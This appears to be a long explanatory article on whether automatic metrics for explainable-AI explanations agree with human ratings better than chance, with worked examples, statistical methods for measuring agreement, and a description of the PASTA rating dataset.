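# Do automatic metrics of explanation quality agree with human ratings better than chance?

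## What the metrics measure and why they stand in for people

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A large neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for an output just by looking at them. Researchers have built many methods that produce explanations, and they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. They usually use a formula that scores explanations automatically. Only experiments can show whether these scores agree with what people think of the same explanations.

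Suppose a bank's model takes four facts about a loan applicant (missed payments, debt, income and years at the current address) and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.80, while a typical applicant scores 0.10. A *feature attribution* explains the refusal by giving each input a number for its influence on the output, in this case 0.40 for missed payments, 0.20 for debt, 0.10 for income and 0 for years at address. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and the attribution usually appears as a heatmap, or *saliency map*. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. With no missed payments and everything else the same, this applicant would have scored 0.40 and received the loan.

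### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided the ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds, and researchers still use this division.

- *Application-grounded evaluation* gives the explanation to its intended users in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do that work better.
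- *Human-grounded evaluation* uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change in the input to change the output.
- *Functionally grounded evaluation* involves no people. A formula serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

A functionally grounded metric ("metric" from here on) is a formula that scores an explanation without anyone judging that explanation.

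Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such formulas most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the property that the formula scores. For example, showing that a new method is sparser than its rivals counts in its favour only if human experiments have shown that sparsity is desirable. They allowed exceptions where a method is still immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem.

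Researchers use automatic metrics in place of people mostly for practical reasons. User studies take time, money and often ethics board approval. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected further arguments from the literature: results from user studies rarely replicate, crowdsourcing platforms pay badly, and small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. Some researchers also hold that human opinion is the wrong standard in principle, a dispute that affects how to interpret any disagreement between scores and ratings.

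### Deletion and insertion

The best-known metrics for saliency maps test an attribution by changing the input. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two of them, *deletion* and *insertion*. For deletion, a program removes pixels from the image in order of attributed importance, most important first, and reruns the model after each step. It plots the probability of the originally predicted class against the share of the image removed, and the deletion score is the area under that curve. A lower score is better, because the probability falls early if the map marked the pixels that mattered. For insertion, the program starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

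The sum can be worked out by hand for a loan model with four features. In this example, "removing" a feature means replacing the applicant's value with a typical applicant's. The model starts from the typical risk of 0.10 and adds 0.40 for missed payments, 0.20 for debt, 0.10 for income and nothing for years at address. Explanation A is the attribution given earlier, which matches these contributions. Explanation B swaps two of them, giving 0.10 to missed payments and 0.40 to income.

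| Features removed | Risk, in A's order | Risk, in B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.40 (missed payments) | 0.70 (income) |
| Two | 0.20 (debt) | 0.50 (debt) |
| Three | 0.10 (income) | 0.10 (missed payments) |
| Four | 0.10 (years at address) | 0.10 (years at address) |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. With straight lines joining the points, the area for A is 0.25 × (0.80/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10/2) = 0.2875. For B it is 0.25 × (0.80/2 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10/2) = 0.4375. A random order of the four features would average 0.45, so B is only slightly better than random. The insertion scores are 0.6125 for A and 0.4625 for B.

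In this toy model the two areas for any order always add up to 0.90, so insertion gives no information beyond deletion. This does not hold for real networks. As *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out, deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that are more spread out. A method can therefore rank high on one metric and low on the other.

What replaces a removed pixel also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that pasting a patch of an image onto a plain background can add evidence that wasn't in the image. For example, a classifier may identify an oval patch as a balloon. To reduce this problem, they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

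In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) compared the internal representations of masked and unmasked images in a network trained on bird photographs. With 40 per cent of an image masked, its representation was already far from those of ordinary photographs. The drop in probability after masking may therefore partly reflect how the network processes unusual images, rather than which pixels it relied on in the original.

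Gomez and colleagues also object that deletion and insertion use only the order of the features and ignore the size of their values. They rescaled the values of one saliency map so that the highlighted area ranged from broad to small. The versions looked quite different but had identical deletion and insertion scores. A person might well prefer one version to another, and neither metric could reflect that preference.

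Other metrics of this family do use the numbers, or combine several removals. *Infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, compares the change in output that the attribution implies with the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

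Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi$ the attribution and $I$ a random change to the input. Lower infidelity is better. If $I$ removes one feature of the loan application at a time, explanation A has an infidelity of 0. Explanation B is wrong by 0.30 on two of the four features, so its infidelity is 0.045.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) uses a score with two parts. *Sufficiency* is high when disturbing the pixels the map marks as irrelevant hardly changes the model's output, and *necessity* is high when disturbing the pixels it marks as relevant changes the output a lot. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a map has to do reasonably well on both to score well.

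### Stability and sparseness

A different family scores how steady an explanation is. If two applicants differ by a few pounds of income and the model treats them alike, their explanations should look alike as well. Yeh and colleagues defined *max-sensitivity* (MaxSensitivity in some software) as the largest change in the explanation that any small change in the input can bring about:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

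The radius $r$ sets how large a change to the input still counts as small. Nobody can try every nearby input, so a program samples some at random and keeps the largest change in the explanation that it finds. A lower score is better. If the largest change for the refused applicant moves the number for missed payments from 0.40 to 0.30 and leaves the other numbers the same, the max-sensitivity is 0.10.

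Yeh and colleagues noted that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on this metric, so an attribution that gave every feature 0.25 for every applicant would score perfectly but contain no information. They therefore aimed to improve stability while also monitoring infidelity, and showed that moderate smoothing of an attribution can improve both. The two metrics have since become standard, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods.

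*Sparseness* measures how far an attribution concentrates on a few features. The usual formula is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to the absolute values of an attribution. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives it in this form, with the $d$ absolute values sorted from smallest to largest:

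$$G(\phi) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

An even spread gives 0. A single non-zero feature gives $1 - 1/d$, which is 0.75 for the loan and very close to 1 for an image with thousands of pixels. Explanation A scores 0.46. An alternative is the L1/L2 ratio, which divides the sum of the absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1 for a single non-zero feature to $\sqrt{d}$ for an even spread so, unlike with the first measure, a lower value means a sparser explanation. For A it is 0.70/0.458, or about 1.53.

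Explanation B has the same Gini index and L1/L2 ratio as A because it contains the same four numbers in different places. Neither formula involves the model. Calling a high Gini index "good" therefore depends on an assumption that *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* states explicitly, that sparser maps are easier for people to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of assumption tested first. Counterfactuals have their own formulas, such as one for the distance between the changed input and the original.

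### Faithfulness, plausibility and forward simulation

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two. They warned that a judge who is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending forecast, and believes it shows the model's real reasoning, may be worse off than with no explanation. In the loan example, B is the less faithful explanation, yet a loan officer who expects income to come first might find it more sensible. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Petsiuk and colleagues imagined a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it; a saliency map that highlights the road would be faithful but would look like a mistake.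 Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Deletion, insertion and infidelity are meant to measure faithfulness. Other metrics are closer to measuring plausibility, even though no person judges the explanation. One is the *pointing game*, which counts how often the brightest point of a saliency map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object.

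Studies can also test how well people use an explanation, besides asking their opinion of it. In *forward simulation*, a participant receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan model, participants might first study past applications with the attributions and decisions, then see new applications with only the attributions and predict which ones the model refused. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output. It measures performance, and a participant who rates an explanation highly may still predict badly with it.

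### How often researchers ask people

Nauta and colleagues give the most careful count of how explanation methods are evaluated. They examined 312 papers that introduced a new method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 per cent and a user study in 22 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the user studies, or around 16 papers, involved experts in the field of application. The categories overlap, but the percentages imply that between 36 and 45 per cent of the papers relied on metrics without a user study. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

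*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, the team could confirm a human study in only 128, or 0.7 per cent. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text. Their pool was also far broader than a set of papers proposing new methods. The 0.7 per cent is probably a serious undercount, but they note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent. Their findings on the quality of the studies may be more informative. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

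Researchers keep proposing new metrics. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, identified 362 publications that had proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted these metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly target faithfulness, but no single way of measuring it is generally accepted. Far less attention has gone to how metric scores relate to the people who read explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe the step from a faithful explanation to human understanding as largely untested.

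Dembinsky and colleagues also observed that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. A deletion score of 0.29 means little until it is compared with another explanation's score, such as 0.44. The practical question is therefore whether people tend to give the higher rating to whichever of two explanations has the better score.

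## What counts as agreement better than chance

Suppose a metric and a group of people each rank the same five saliency maps. The metric ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the people rank them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. Five maps make ten pairs, and the rankings disagree on two of them (maps 2 and 3, and maps 4 and 5). *Pairwise agreement*, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings, is 80 per cent. A score unrelated to the ratings would get half the pairs right on average, so the *chance baseline* here is 50 per cent. But 80 per cent of ten pairs is weak evidence that the metric beats chance, because a random order of five maps does at least this well about 12 per cent of the time. Several common designs need a baseline other than 50 per cent.

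Researchers who build metrics for machine translation and automatic summaries also check them against human ratings, so they faced these problems years earlier. Most of their statistical advice applies to explanation metrics too.

### The measures

| Measure | What it compares | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | The order of two explanations | 50%, if there are no ties |
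| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | Ranks | 0 |
| Pearson's correlation | The scores themselves, against a straight line | 0 |
| Weighted kappa | Rating categories, with larger misses costing more | 0 |
| Cross-validated R² | Predicted ratings and actual ratings | 0 or below |

*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) defines *Kendall's tau* as the probability that a pair has the same order on both variables minus the probability that it has opposite orders. For the five maps it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without ties, pairwise agreement equals (1 + tau)/2, so the two measures contain the same information. *Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and for the five maps it is 0.8.

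*Pearson's correlation* can differ a lot from the other two. It is lower than they are when a metric ranks everything correctly but its relationship to the ratings is curved, and a single extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of translation metrics, gives a small example in which adding one distant point raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82. Infidelity is a squared error and can have a long tail, so a few odd maps could distort Pearson's correlation in the same way in a study of explanations.

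*Weighted kappa* applies when the metric outputs a rating on the same scale that people use:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of explanations that get rating $i$ from the metric and $j$ from people. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two ratings were unrelated, which is the frequency of $i$ in the metric's ratings times the frequency of $j$ in the human ones. With these quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kazmierczak and colleagues use this version of kappa for a network trained to predict human ratings of explanations. Kappa doesn't suit deletion or infidelity scores because they have no rating categories.

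Chance-corrected measures can give a much lower figure than a rank correlation on the same data, because a metric can rank items in roughly the same order as people do and still rate them differently. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a language model's ratings of how relevant summaries were. Spearman's correlation with the median human rating was 0.53, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to weighted kappa, was 0.25.

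*Cross-validated R²* measures how well one or more metrics predict ratings. A program fits a model on, say, four fifths of the explanations, predicts the ratings of the remaining fifth, and repeats this until it has predicted every rating once. R² is 1 minus the squared error of these predictions divided by the squared error of always guessing the average rating. A useless model tends to score below 0 because it has fitted noise. If the model is instead scored on the same explanations it was fitted on, a useless model scores above 0 on average, and its expected score rises with the number of metrics. For example, seven columns of random numbers account for an average of 7/29, or 24 per cent, of the variance in the ratings of 30 explanations.

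### From a correlation to a share of pairs

A correlation of 0.3 means little to most readers. If the metric scores and the ratings follow a joint normal distribution, a simple formula turns Pearson's $r$ into pairwise agreement:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula follows from comparing two explanations chosen at random. The difference in their metric scores and the difference in their ratings are also jointly normal with correlation $r$. After rescaling, the differences for many such pairs form a round cloud of points. Both differences are positive in one wedge of the cloud and negative in an equal wedge on the opposite side. Each wedge has an angle of 90 degrees plus the arcsine of $r$, and the formula is the share of the full circle that the two wedges cover.

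Dunlap proposed the conversion in 1994. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) explains it using the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. The taller of two fathers has a 63 per cent chance of having the taller son. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the corresponding formulas for rank correlations, which in large samples are (6/π) arcsin($r$/2) for Spearman's rho and (2/π) arcsin($r$) for Kendall's tau.

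| Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

A Kendall's tau of 0.33 and a Pearson's correlation of 0.50 represent the same strength of agreement. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.5 "large", but a metric with that correlation still ranks one in three pairs of explanations in the opposite order from human raters.

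Ratings on a four-point scale are not normally distributed, and many metric scores aren't either, so the conversion is only approximate. Averages over many raters are closer to normal. Researchers who have the raw data can count the pairs instead.

### When 50 per cent is the wrong baseline

Ties are the most common problem. If people use all five points of a scale equally often, a fifth of random pairs will have tied ratings. Suppose 30 per cent of pairs are tied. Dropping the ties or counting each as half right gives a chance baseline of 50 per cent, but counting them as errors lowers it to 35 per cent. Agreement of 45 per cent would then be better than chance, even though it is below 50 per cent.

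Versions of Kendall's tau differ in the same way. If raters mark half of all maps "good" and half "bad", half the pairs are tied in the ratings. A metric that puts every good map above every bad one then gets a plain tau of only 0.5. A common variant, tau-b, partly corrects for ties and gives 0.71. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores tied pairs and gives 1. Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma for this reason. They also found that the standard significance tests for tau and Spearman's correlation assume data without ties, and worked out corrected versions.

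Dropping ties throws away the cases in which people saw no difference. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore count a pair tied in the human ratings as correct if the metric ties it too. They also treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties, and choose for each metric the threshold that gives the highest agreement. In their English–German data, about half the pairs were tied in the human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. The best metric reached 60.5 per cent agreement. Giving every translation the same score reached 53.4 per cent, so the best metric beat this trivial rule by about seven points.

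Tied scores can accidentally inflate a metric's average correlation. Kendall's tau is undefined when all the scores in a group are equal, and software usually leaves such groups out of the average. A metric that produces many ties can therefore have its hardest groups excluded. One translation metric averaged 0.281 and another 0.270, but the first average covered 773 source sentences and the second covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, the second metric was ahead, at 0.296.

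A "no difference" option creates a similar problem. Guessing at random among the three answers matches people one time in three. But if people choose "no difference" in half of the comparisons, always giving that answer matches them 50 per cent of the time, and a metric that never produces ties matches them 25 per cent of the time by chance.

To avoid unclear cases, some studies keep only the comparisons on which all annotators agree. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026), which tests metrics for speech recognition, did this. Annotators were unanimous on 48 per cent of the comparisons, against 25 per cent expected from random choices. On those, the better of two commonly used error rates matched their preference 86 per cent of the time. If that metric did no better than a coin toss on the rest, it would match the majority in about 67 per cent of all comparisons. Both figures are legitimate,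 but the 86 per cent applies only to the unanimous comparisons.

The baseline also rises when people tend to prefer one method's explanations. Suppose a study compares two ways of producing saliency maps and people prefer the first in 70 per cent of pairs. Always picking the first method, regardless of the maps, then scores 70 per cent. A metric can get the same score by detecting some trait of that method's maps, such as smooth edges, so 70 per cent would not be evidence that it can tell a good map from a bad one.

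A similar case occurs in Elangovan and colleagues' data. Human raters were unanimous on 26 comparisons of two chatbots, and they preferred the same chatbot in 92 per cent of them. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the raters in 85 per cent, less than the 92 per cent it would have reached by always choosing that chatbot. Randolph's kappa, which treats all answers as equally likely by chance, was high, at 0.77, but Krippendorff's alpha, which calculates chance agreement from the answers actually given, was −0.05.

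The baseline also changes when researchers compare whole rankings of methods. Three methods have six possible orders, so a random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly. Four methods have 24 orders and five have 120. In a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, even a perfect match isn't significant with fewer than five methods.

### How sure a result is

Suppose a metric agrees with people on 60 of 100 independent pairs, and the right baseline is 50 per cent. This result is borderline. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 50 if the metric carried no information, is about 0.06, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

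The pairs usually aren't independent, though. Perhaps ten raters judged ten pairs each, and some of them share the metric's bias towards small, sharp maps while others don't. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the outcomes from one rater are. With $n$ pairs in total, $m$ per rater and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

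For $\rho = 0.2$, the 100 pairs are equivalent to 100/2.8, or about 36, independent pairs. The interval widens to roughly 44 to 76 per cent, and the p-value rises to about 0.23. Asking the same ten people to judge a hundred pairs each would barely help, because those 1,000 pairs would be equivalent to only 48 independent ones. If a hundred people judged ten pairs each, the 1,000 pairs would be equivalent to 357. Images also cause clustering, because an image that is hard to explain can affect every pair that comes from it.

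A *permutation test* builds the chance baseline from the data. In a study with four saliency maps for each of 50 images, a program shuffles the four metric scores among each image's maps, recomputes the agreement with human ratings, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that agree with the ratings at least as well as the real scores do. Shuffling within images keeps differences between easy and hard images out of the result. If each rater saw a different set of explanations, shuffling within raters does the same for differences between strict and lenient raters. When several people rated the same map, all of its ratings must be paired with the same shuffled score, because treating them as separate observations would exaggerate the evidence.

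The shuffle can also control for raters favouring one method. Exchanging scores only among maps made by the same method preserves any agreement that comes from differences between methods. The shuffled agreement may then centre on 65 or 70 per cent, and the real scores have to agree with the ratings more often than that.

The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for the agreement. A program draws a new sample of raters and explanations from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the agreement. It does this many times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. How far the result generalises depends on what the program resamples. If it resamples images and keeps the raters fixed, the interval applies to new images judged by the same raters.

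In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (2021), Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested confidence intervals for the correlation between summarisation metrics and human ratings. They split the systems and input documents into halves, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. For system-level correlations, nominal 95 per cent intervals that resampled only the documents contained the correlation in 58 to 70 per cent of trials. Resampling both systems and documents raised this to 82 to 98 per cent. This is a reason to resample explanation methods too when a claim is meant to cover methods outside the study.

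The intervals for real metrics were wide. On one dataset with 16 systems and 100 articles, the interval for Kendall's tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a standard metric that counts short word sequences shared with a reference summary. ROUGE-2 could therefore misrank anywhere from 9 to 54 per cent of the pairs of systems. Many studies of explanations use less data than this.

*Mixed-effects models* handle raters and images in a single equation:

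$$\text{rating} = a + b \times \text{score} + \text{rater effect} + \text{image effect} + \text{noise}$$

The rater effect accounts for how generously each person rates, and the image effect accounts for how highly explanations of each image are rated in general. The chance baseline is $b = 0$. A logistic version handles choices between two explanations. If raters differ in how closely their ratings track the metric, the model should also let $b$ vary between raters, or its interval for $b$ will be too narrow. These models use the ratings more fully than a permutation test, but they rest on more assumptions and become unstable with few raters or images.

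### Detectable and useful

A large enough study can detect agreement that is too weak to be useful. With 10,000 independent ratings, a correlation of 0.02 between a metric and human ratings is statistically significant, but it corresponds to the two ranking only 50.6 per cent of pairs of explanations in the same order. Such a metric is better than chance, but a developer who used it to choose between two explanations would do little better than choosing at random.

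Small studies have the opposite problem: they can miss real correlations. A study needs about 85 independent explanations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and almost 800 for a correlation of 0.1. With 30 explanations, it would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly two times in three. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, acknowledge that their 25 or 30 explanations per dataset were enough to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. They argue that these are the correlations that matter, because a metric has to correlate strongly with human ratings to replace them. This standard is reasonable for replacing human ratings, but it would be too strict for someone who only wants a metric to filter out the worst explanations.

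A failure to find agreement is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If a metric and human raters agree on exactly 50 of 100 independent pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 40 to 60 per cent, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. To show that agreement is absent, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide which differences from chance are too small to matter, for instance anything between 45 and 55 per cent, and then check that a 90 per cent confidence interval fits inside that range. If the true agreement is 50 per cent, a study needs around 860 independent pairs for an 80 per cent chance of passing this test.

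### The ceiling set by the raters

People disagree with each other about explanations, and this limits how well any metric can agree with them. The classical formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{metric}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{ratings}}}$$

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. A metric that always gives the same score to the same explanation has a reliability of 1. Max-sensitivity is slightly less reliable because it is computed from a random sample of nearby inputs. Human ratings are usually much less reliable.

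Suppose the reliability of a single person's rating is 0.2. A perfect metric, one that exactly matched the average opinion of a very large crowd, would then correlate with single ratings at only √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and agree with one rater on about 65 per cent of pairs. Averaging five people's ratings raises the reliability to 0.56 and the highest possible correlation to 0.75, or 77 per cent of pairs. With 24 raters, the limits are 0.93 and 88 per cent. An observed correlation of 0.3 is therefore modest if the ratings are averages over 24 people, but with single ratings it would imply a correlation of 0.67 with the crowd's average opinion.

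The ceiling for a metric is different from the level of agreement between people. In the same example, two individual raters would correlate at 0.2 and agree on only 56 per cent of pairs. A metric could easily exceed both figures and still be far from the crowd's opinion.

Elangovan and colleagues show that comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can be misleading. They had a language model judge whether one sentence follows from another and compared its answers with labels from five people per item. Over all items, the model's agreement with the human majority (alpha 0.72) was slightly higher than agreement among the people (0.70). On the 58 per cent of items where all five people agreed, the model's agreement with them was only 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the people. On the most disputed items, the figures were 0.37 for the model and 0.04 for the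 people. In a simulation, even random labels could look as good as human ones when most of the items were disputed.

They recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This is good advice, but the 1.00 follows automatically from selecting unanimous items, so the gap of 0.17 somewhat overstates how far the model falls short of a typical person. Their comparison also depends on how the human ratings are combined. For one set of summaries, the model's correlation with the human ratings was 0.49 using medians and 0.60 using means.

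*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), which studies metrics for personalised text, reports where each metric falls between a trivial baseline and human performance. A similar scale would work for pairs of explanations. If chance agreement is 50 per cent and the ceiling is 65, a metric with 60 per cent agreement is two thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling.

### Single explanations and whole methods

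Researchers can calculate agreement over single explanations (the *explanation level*) or over the average scores of entire explanation methods (the *method level*). Agreement can be positive at one level and negative at the other. In the table below, three methods each explain three images. Each cell gives the metric score, then the human rating, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
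|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 4, 6 |
| B | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| C | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 | 6, 4 |

Over the nine explanations, Pearson's correlation is 0.80 and 75 per cent of the 36 pairs are in the same order. But the metric's average scores rank the methods in the reverse of the human order, with C first instead of A. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between the images. Image 3 is easy to explain and gets high scores from both the metric and people, while image 1 gets low scores from both. Within each image, the metric reverses the human order of every pair.

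A metric and people can also agree on every image but disagree on the averages, even when differences between images don't affect the pooled result. Suppose method A gets metric scores of 6, 6 and 1 on three images, and method B gets 5, 5 and 9. People rate A at 4, 4 and 3, and B at 3, 3 and 4. The metric and the people both favour A on the first two images and B on the third. But A has the higher average rating, while B has the higher average metric score because of its large lead on the third image.

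To expose this kind of problem, translation researchers have built metrics that deliberately lack information they need. One of these *sentinel metrics*, from *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella and colleagues, 2024), uses the source sentence but not the translation, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) found that it correlated with human scores at 0.26 when they pooled all translations, which ranked it 13th among 26 metrics and ahead of several in regular use. It had learned which sentences are hard to translate, but its correlation within each source sentence was 0. In a study of saliency maps, a score based on the image alone would be an equally easy control.

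The right level for measuring agreement depends on how the metric will be used. Someone choosing between explanations of one image needs agreement within images, and someone choosing a method to build into a product needs it at the method level. Pooled agreement is relevant to a tool that warns users about poor explanations, where it helps to know that an image is hard to explain. Studies often don't specify the intended use. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed metrics for generated text and found that their inventors had validated them at different levels, on different tasks and with different correlation measures, so the good results they all reported are hard to compare.

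Results at the method level also depend heavily on which methods are included. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses translation metrics whose correlation with human scores reached 0.9 over a large group of systems but was sometimes negative among the best four. A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. A random heatmap, which researchers often include as a control, could have this effect in a study of explanations. Checking that a metric gives random heatmaps low scores is worthwhile, but researchers should leave them out when calculating the correlation among serious methods.

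### Many tests, and metrics without a fixed direction

Liedeker and colleagues compare seven metrics with six kinds of rating on three datasets, which makes 126 comparisons. At the 5 per cent level, about six would be significant even if no metric were related to any rating. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0004. Deutsch, Dror and Roth used it when they compared summarisation metrics with each other. The correction makes real relationships harder to detect, especially in small studies, so naming a few main comparisons in advance helps. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models as judges, preregistered nine primary comparisons and left an exploratory one out of the correction.

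Picking the best metric after seeing the results has the same effect as running many tests. If seven independent metrics contain no information, the best of them will agree with people on about 57 of 100 pairs on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the metric on one set of explanations and measuring its agreement on another.

Researchers should also write down which direction of each metric counts as better before collecting any ratings, and report agreement below 50 per cent as disagreement. The inventors of deletion and insertion stated which direction is better. The choice is less obvious for sparseness, since some people may like a map that marks one small spot and others may want to see the whole object. If researchers choose the direction after seeing the ratings, agreement can never fall below 50 per cent, and a useless metric would average 54 per cent on 100 independent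 pairs and 59 per cent on 20.

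## Ratings of image explanations

To compare a metric with human ratings map by map, researchers have to compute it on the same maps that people rated. Many rating studies don't do this. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) had 65 participants rate maps of 20 images but averaged its metrics over 1,000 test images per dataset. Fewer studies compute metrics on the rated maps, and the largest of these uses the PASTA dataset.

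### The PASTA dataset

Kazmierczak and colleagues took 1,000 images, 250 from each of four collections: indoor scenes, common objects, a set of cats, dogs and cars, and historic buildings. They used seven image classifiers and 20 explanation methods. Fourteen methods produce saliency maps, and the other six list concepts, such as "wheel" or "pointed arch", with a weight for each. Many methods work with several classifiers, so there were 46 combinations of method and classifier. The team sampled about 21 of these for each image, which produced about 21,100 explanations in total.

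Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

| Question | What the annotators judged | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Whether the explanation matches how they would explain the predicted class themselves | 0.85 |
| Q2 | Whether they can trust the explanation | 0.85 |
| Q3 | Whether it is easy to understand | 0.73 |
| Q4 | Whether people of any background or culture could understand it | 0.75 |
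| Q5 | How much it changes after a light change to the image that leaves the prediction the same | 0.85 |
| Q6 | How much it changes after a strong change to the image that alters the prediction | 0.80 |

A low rating on Q5 is good, because an explanation should stay the same when the prediction does. The changes to the images included blurring, cropping, masking and colour shifts.

The 24 annotators all lived in India and were aged 19 to 37. They weren't typical lay users, because the team trained them in deep learning and the explanation methods beforehand and met them weekly to clear up confusion. The paper states that each annotated 147 explanations, but if five people annotated each of the 21,100 explanations, the average would be about 4,400 per person. The figure of 147 may refer to a single batch.

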